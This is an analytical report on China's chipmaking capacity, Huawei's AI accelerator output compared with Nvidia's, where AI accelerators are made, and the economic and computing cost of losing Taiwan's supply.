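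Full fabs and rising prices suggest that there is no glut in 2026. They don't rule out a later one, because they partly reflect the AI boom, which has increased demand even for older products such as power and controller chips. Foreign suppliers can lose Chinese customers even without a glut. If China reaches 30% of world capacity, it will probably have to export more or leave some fabs idle, unless its share of demand has also grown.

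### Making 7 nm-class chips without EUV

Export controls have constrained China much more at advanced nodes than at mature ones. They keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines out of China. But Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China can still buy the Dutch company ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7 nm-class logic, and that even some SMIC sites may receive it.

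Many restrictions on etching, deposition and inspection equipment depend on what the buyer intends to make. The think tank CSIS found that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, obtained such tools after telling US suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match new US controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile.

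The difficulty with DUV is the wavelength of its light. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from a standard formula:

half the distance between neighbouring lines = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes the range of angles over which the lens gathers light, and k cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, so the lines they print in one exposure must be at least 71 nm apart. A 7 nm-class chip needs some lines about 40 nm apart, which EUV machines can print in one exposure because their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

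SMIC gets around the limit with multipatterning, which builds one dense layer from several coarser patterns. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line and then prints the lines in between. Each pass requires another round of coating, exposure, development and etching, and the new pattern has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. A layer can take two or more passes where EUV needs one, which slows production and creates more chances for defects.

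SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P fits about 224 million. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of an N+3 phone chip also found a significant gap in efficiency.

Defects hurt AI accelerators more than phone chips because the dies, the individual pieces of silicon, are larger. If defects fall at random, then:

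yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die would yield 12%. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes for this reason that N+3 is not viable for data-centre AI chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, seems to have responded by shrinking its dies. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller dies would raise yield from about 18% to 35%.

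### How many advanced wafers China makes

Estimates of China's advanced output differ by more than a factor of two. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cited people briefed on the plans who put output below 20,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated SMIC's capacity alone at more than twice that. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, is starting 7 nm production, joining SMIC at advanced nodes.

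| Source | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia | all of China, early 2026 | under 20,000 |
| Nikkei Asia | national target for 2027–2028 | 100,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC at 7 nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC at 7 nm and below, 2026 | 60,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC at 7 nm and below, 2027 | 80,000 |
| CSIS, via Wccftech | SMIC's 7 nm target for the end of 2025 | 50,000 |
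| Heise | Hua Hong at 7 nm, end of 2026 | several thousand |

Nikkei Asia describes output, while Patel and colleagues describe capacity, so idle machines could account for some of the difference. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because SMIC's fabs overall are almost full.

Either estimate casts doubt on BCG's forecast that China will have 2% of logic capacity below 10 nm in 2032. SEMI expected worldwide capacity at 7 nm and newer to be 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026, of which 20,000 would be 1.7% and 60,000 would be 5.2%. Even if world capacity doubled by 2032, China would need only about 46,000 wafers a month for a 2% share, roughly what Patel and colleagues think SMIC had at the end of 2025. The forecast will probably prove too low unless Nikkei Asia's figure is right and China's expansion stalls. A higher share of wafer capacity would still overstate China's position, because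 its wafers hold fewer transistors and yield fewer working chips than TSMC's.

### Whether logic or memory limits Huawei

The number of accelerators that a given supply of wafers can produce is:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C, and CSIS put SMIC's yield at 20%. If Huawei received 20,000 wafers a month, which is Nikkei Asia's ceiling for the whole country and a third of SMIC's 2026 capacity according to Patel and colleagues, the result would be:

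20,000 × 80 × 0.20 ÷ 2 = 160,000 chips a month

That is about 1.9 million a year before packaging losses. But each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. Patel and colleagues expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. SMIC would need only about 2,600 logic wafers a month to make 250,000 chips, so HBM supply would limit production even if SMIC's output matched the lowest estimates.

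Huawei's past production relied on foreign parts, which hid this shortage. TSMC made about 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export rules, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) equates them to about a million Nvidia H100s. Chinese companies also acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the US announcing HBM controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. The roughly 800,000 Ascends Huawei made in 2025 are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese fabs can supply.

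Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with only a small part using domestic HBM.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

*Epoch AI's median estimates. It describes the figures for smuggling as highly speculative.*

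The 240,000 figure may be too high. By August 2026, CXMT had begun making only small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that its yields had reached just 20–30% by October. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source. TrendForce relays a report that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027.

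Others see logic as the constraint. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage of wafers, and Nikkei Asia says that the government helps decide who gets them. The two accounts are compatible because Huawei, which has the best access to SMIC, runs out of HBM first, while smaller designers may struggle to get wafers at all. Chips such as the 950PR use slower memory, which relieves the HBM shortage but increases demand for logic wafers.

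### Ascend output compared with Nvidia's

By number of chips, Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends would be about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. By computing power the gap is far wider. Epoch AI converts both totals into H100 equivalents, using each chip's peak arithmetic speed, and gets 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

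Huawei's share reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The real gap with Nvidia may be larger, since peak speed doesn't reflect Nvidia's more mature software.

Other estimates of Huawei's chip output vary widely. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei plans to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, deliberately assumes a high figure of 2 million chips.

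| Source | Ascend chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, domestic HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | not given |
| IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's plan | 600,000 910Cs, plus other models | not given |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| CFR, high case | 2 million | 4% |

CFR expects Huawei's share to fall to 2% in 2027 even if it makes 4 million chips, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. According to Epoch AI, Huawei would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's computing power through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM.

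Additional memory would help Huawei less over time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, it estimates, the HBM gap shrinks to 11 times but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei's main disadvantage would then be shifting from CXMT's memory output to the performance of Huawei's own chips, which depends partly on the processes SMIC can run without EUV.

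## Where AI accelerators are made, and what losing Taiwan would cost

Nvidia's lead over Huawei depends on factories that Nvidia doesn't own, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea. Google, AMD and Amazon, the other large American designers of AI accelerators, rely on the same factories. A blockade or war that cut off Taiwan would stop most of the supply of new accelerators, though those already in data centres would keep running.

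### From wafer to finished package

Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, combines two large processor dies with 288 GB of HBM. Nvidia recently started shipping it, according to Epoch AI, but recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

| Step | Company | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States |
| Processor dies at 3 nm | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory (HBM4, the newest generation) | Samsung and SK Hynix | South Korea |
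| Joining the dies and memory (CoWoS) | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Mounting on a substrate, and some testing | TSMC and ASE | Taiwan |

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies on top of a base die, which connects them to the processor. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4 nm process, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). But SK Hynix chose TSMC to make its base dies, so a shutdown in Taiwan would also disrupt memory production in South Korea.

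CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer full of wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processors and memory. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships, and that CoWoS packaging happens about eight weeks before shipping.

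### The scarcest input sets the output

An accelerator missing any one of these parts is useless, so:

accelerators = the smallest number that the supply of logic dies, HBM or packaging allows

*AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) gives TSMC's monthly capacity targets as 165,000 wafers at 3 nm and 125,000 wafers for CoWoS. HBM makers don't publish their output in stacks, but their sales allow a rough estimate. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein put HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. If Micron, the third supplier, kept its second-quarter share of 18%, total sales were about $20 billion, or $6.6 billion a month.

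The average DRAM price that quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). At that price, the memory for one Rubin costs about $4,400.

| Input | Monthly supply | Use per accelerator | Most Rubins a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 165,000 wafers | 2 dies | 3.2 million |
| HBM | $6.6 billion | $4,400 | 1.5 million |
| CoWoS | 125,000 wafers | 1 package | 1.25 million |

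*Illustrative calculation. It assumes 64 processor dies per logic wafer, 60% of them usable, and ten packages per CoWoS wafer. It also assumes that all of the supply goes to Rubin.*

Packaging is the tightest limit here, but only by a small margin. If HBM costs a quarter more per gigabit than average DRAM, memory becomes the tightest limit instead. Logic wafers are much less scarce, since 1.25 million Rubins would use only about 65,000 of the 165,000.

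In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of logic wafers at 3 to 5 nm, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but had to wait for new packaging and memory capacity because AI chips already used nearly all the existing supply.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since then. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* also points to HBM, citing a TrendForce projection that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026.

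Packaging capacity is still short, though. In July, TSMC's chairman called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Two months later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of 3 nm and 2 nm wafers as well. Logic will probably become a more serious constraint as accelerators move to 3 nm, where they compete with the newest phone chips for wafers.

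### Logic dies and the role of Arizona

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's production at 3 to 5 nm. Outside China, its share of AI accelerators is probably higher, because all four large American designers use it. Samsung is the main alternative, and its orders include Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU and the Tesla contract. Huawei, which relies on SMIC, adds comparatively little.

No one has published the share of accelerators made in Arizona, but the American designers needed only about 400,000 logic wafers in 2025, or 33,000 a month, based on 12% of Epoch AI's estimate of 3.2 to 3.5 million. When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. That fab could have supplied around 60% of the designers' needs if it had run at full capacity and made nothing else.

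TSMC's Arizona fab makes chips for Nvidia and for other customers, such as Apple. Its 4 nm process suits Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, but not Rubin, which needs 3 nm, and TSMC's 3 nm fab in Arizona has yet to start production.

Packaging is a bigger gap. Some wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging in September 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). A blockade of Taiwan could therefore also prevent processor dies made in Phoenix from becoming usable accelerators.

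### Packaging outside TSMC and outside Taiwan

TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI estimates that it will reach 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. TSMC does not publish a breakdown by country, but its established CoWoS plants are in Taiwan.

Designers have started to look for other suppliers, but some of these also depend on Taiwan. ASE and UMC, two of the companies that stand to gain from the shortage, are Taiwanese and have much of their capacity on the island. Intel and the American packaging company Amkor offer more protection against the loss of Taiwan. Intel has packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia, and Amkor is building one in Arizona. Intel's rival technology, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer.

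The size of these alternatives is hard to establish. If TrendForce is right about a 10% shortfall at the end of 2026, TSMC will be unable to take on around 13,000 wafers a month, and its rivals may not be able to process all of them. Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September, according to 권. Some of that memory may have gone to Intel's plants for packaging, though the export figures do not list buyers.

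### HBM and South Korea

South Korean companies had 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix's share was 64% a year earlier, and Bernstein's estimates put Samsung ahead in the third quarter.

Those are shares of sales by company. By location, South Korea had 52% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2022, Taiwan about 20% and the US 3%, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, who forecast that South Korea's share would rise to 57% by 2032. Samsung and SK Hynix had 66.5% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Their share of revenue is higher than South Korea's share of capacity partly because SK Hynix also makes DRAM in China, and partly because the two companies sell a lot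 of expensive memory.

Micron, the one large HBM supplier outside South Korea, is an American company but makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Losing Taiwan would therefore hurt Micron, and other suppliers could not make up the difference quickly because, according to 凤凰网, most major new memory fabs will not start production until 2028.

### Estimates of the economic cost

Published estimates of the cost of a Taiwan crisis range from half a trillion dollars to more than ten trillion. They cover different events and measure different things.

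| Source | Scenario | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varas and colleagues, 2021 | Taiwan makes no chips for a year | revenue of electronics makers | almost $0.5 trillion |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | blockade | economic activity at risk | well over $2 trillion |
| Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council | sanctions on China's largest banks | trade and financial flows at risk | at least $3 trillion |
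| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | one-year blockade | lost world GDP | 5.3%, or about $5.9 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | war between the US and China | lost world GDP in the first year | 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |

The lowest figure comes from the 2021 SIA/BCG report, as NDTV reported at the time. It counts only the revenue that electronics makers would lose without the chips. It leaves out carmakers' losses, disrupted shipping, sanctions and falling share prices.

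Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, considered a wider range of trade but estimated the activity at risk, not lost GDP. Some of that trade would continue or find other routes. However, the $2 trillion estimate for a blockade excludes other countries' responses and knock-on effects, and Rhodium called it conservative and partial, according to Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*. Rhodium also warned that crucial data on the chip supply chain is not public, in a passage quoted in the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* The $3 trillion estimate comes from a separate study of sanctions, which Rhodium considered politically difficult outside an invasion or war. Adding the two figures would count some of the same trade twice.

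Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives the most detailed account of its assumptions. In its blockade scenario, the world loses access to Taiwan's 62% of cutting-edge logic capacity and 31% of less advanced capacity. Production then falls roughly in line with chip supply, by 60% for products such as smartphones and 30% for cars and home electronics. The US and China also impose 50% tariffs on each other, but chip shortages account for most of the damage.

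In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, trade between the US and China falls to zero, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. Production outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% in other sectors that use chips. Bloomberg also includes a financial shock similar to the one that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Bloomberg had earlier estimated the cost of a war at $10 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, so its estimate changed little in two years.

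Most of these results depend on the assumption that production falls in proportion to chip supply. Losses could be smaller if companies have stockpiles or save scarce chips for their most valuable products, and larger if one missing chip stops a whole production line. Bloomberg calculates that a complete halt in every industry that uses chips would raise the cost of a war to more than 15% of world GDP.

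A 60% fall is almost certainly too low an estimate for AI accelerators, because it reflects Taiwan's share of a broad class of logic capacity, and nearly all accelerators need TSMC's packaging as well as its logic. A fall in AI investment could also make the financial losses larger than those in Bloomberg's model.

### How much computing power a halt would forgo

The world's AI companies had bought computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They would still have that computing power if Taiwan stopped exporting. Installed computing power might grow for a few months as data centres installed chips they had already bought. After that it would barely grow, then slowly shrink as chips failed.

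Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100 equivalents were new that year. Epoch AI also finds that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continues:

added in 2026: 13.3 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million
added in 2027: 33 million × 2.5 ≈ 83 million

The world's total would be about 53 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later. If all new supply stopped throughout 2027, the total would stay at 53 million, 61% lower than it would otherwise have been. The projected addition of 83 million in 2027 is uncertain, because packaging and memory may not grow fast enough to support it. But even if additions stayed at their 2026 level, the world would lose 33 million H100 equivalents, more than it had bought through the end of 2025.

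Some supply would remain. Huawei would still have its domestic production, Samsung and Intel could make some accelerators, and Intel or Amkor might package dies from Arizona. A war would put the Korean supply at risk too, since Bloomberg expects South Korea's GDP to fall by 23%.

The halt would affect AI developers at different times. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. They could keep growing for a while by renting or buying capacity from other users, but this would raise prices and leave less for everyone else.

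### How long recovery would take

If a blockade idled Taiwan's fabs but left them intact, exports could take months to restart, according to Bloomberg Economics. New accelerators would then take about 16 weeks to go from logic production to shipment.

Replacing destroyed fabs would take years. Varas and colleagues estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundry capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion, though a single fab can take more than five years. Packaging lines could probably be replaced sooner. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives equipment delivery times of at least seven to nine months, although companies would also need buildings and trained staff.

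Accelerator production would probably recover before the chip industry as a whole. AI companies need a small share of advanced wafers and can pay more than most other buyers, so they could buy much of the remaining capacity in Arizona and South Korea. They would still have to adapt their designs to Samsung's or Intel's processes, which usually takes more than a year, and find enough packaging capacity.

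### Does the concentration deter war or invite coercion?

Many in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that a war would cost China too much. Bloomberg makes a similar argument in its 2024 study, as published in The Columbian, that a crisis would be so expensive for every side that all have a strong incentive to avoid it. The 2026 estimates support this, with China's GDP falling by 11% in a war and 8.9% in a blockade, compared with 6.6% and 3.2% for the US. Capturing the fabs might not help China much, since Washington could extend its export controls to the island.

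But economic costs deter a government only if it gives them enough weight. Bloomberg Economics considers a Taiwanese move towards permanent separation the most likely trigger for an invasion, and China's leaders might then accept heavy losses. US export controls also weaken the deterrent effect of AI chips, because the fewer advanced accelerators China can buy, the less it loses by stopping their production.

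China could also use this dependence to coerce other governments without invading, for example by requiring customs inspections of ships and aircraft. It could let most cargo through, delay chips or the materials needed to make them, and ease the pressure whenever the consequences became too serious. Chip stocks would run out within weeks in a full blockade, so even a credible threat could push other governments to seek concessions from Taiwan.

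Bloomberg considers a full blockade unlikely because it would carry a high risk of war without guaranteeing China control of Taiwan. The most likely of Bloomberg's five scenarios is rising tension short of a major crisis, which would cost only 0.2% of world GDP in the first year. The silicon shield is therefore a more convincing deterrent to invasion or a full blockade than to limited pressure, which would cost China far less.
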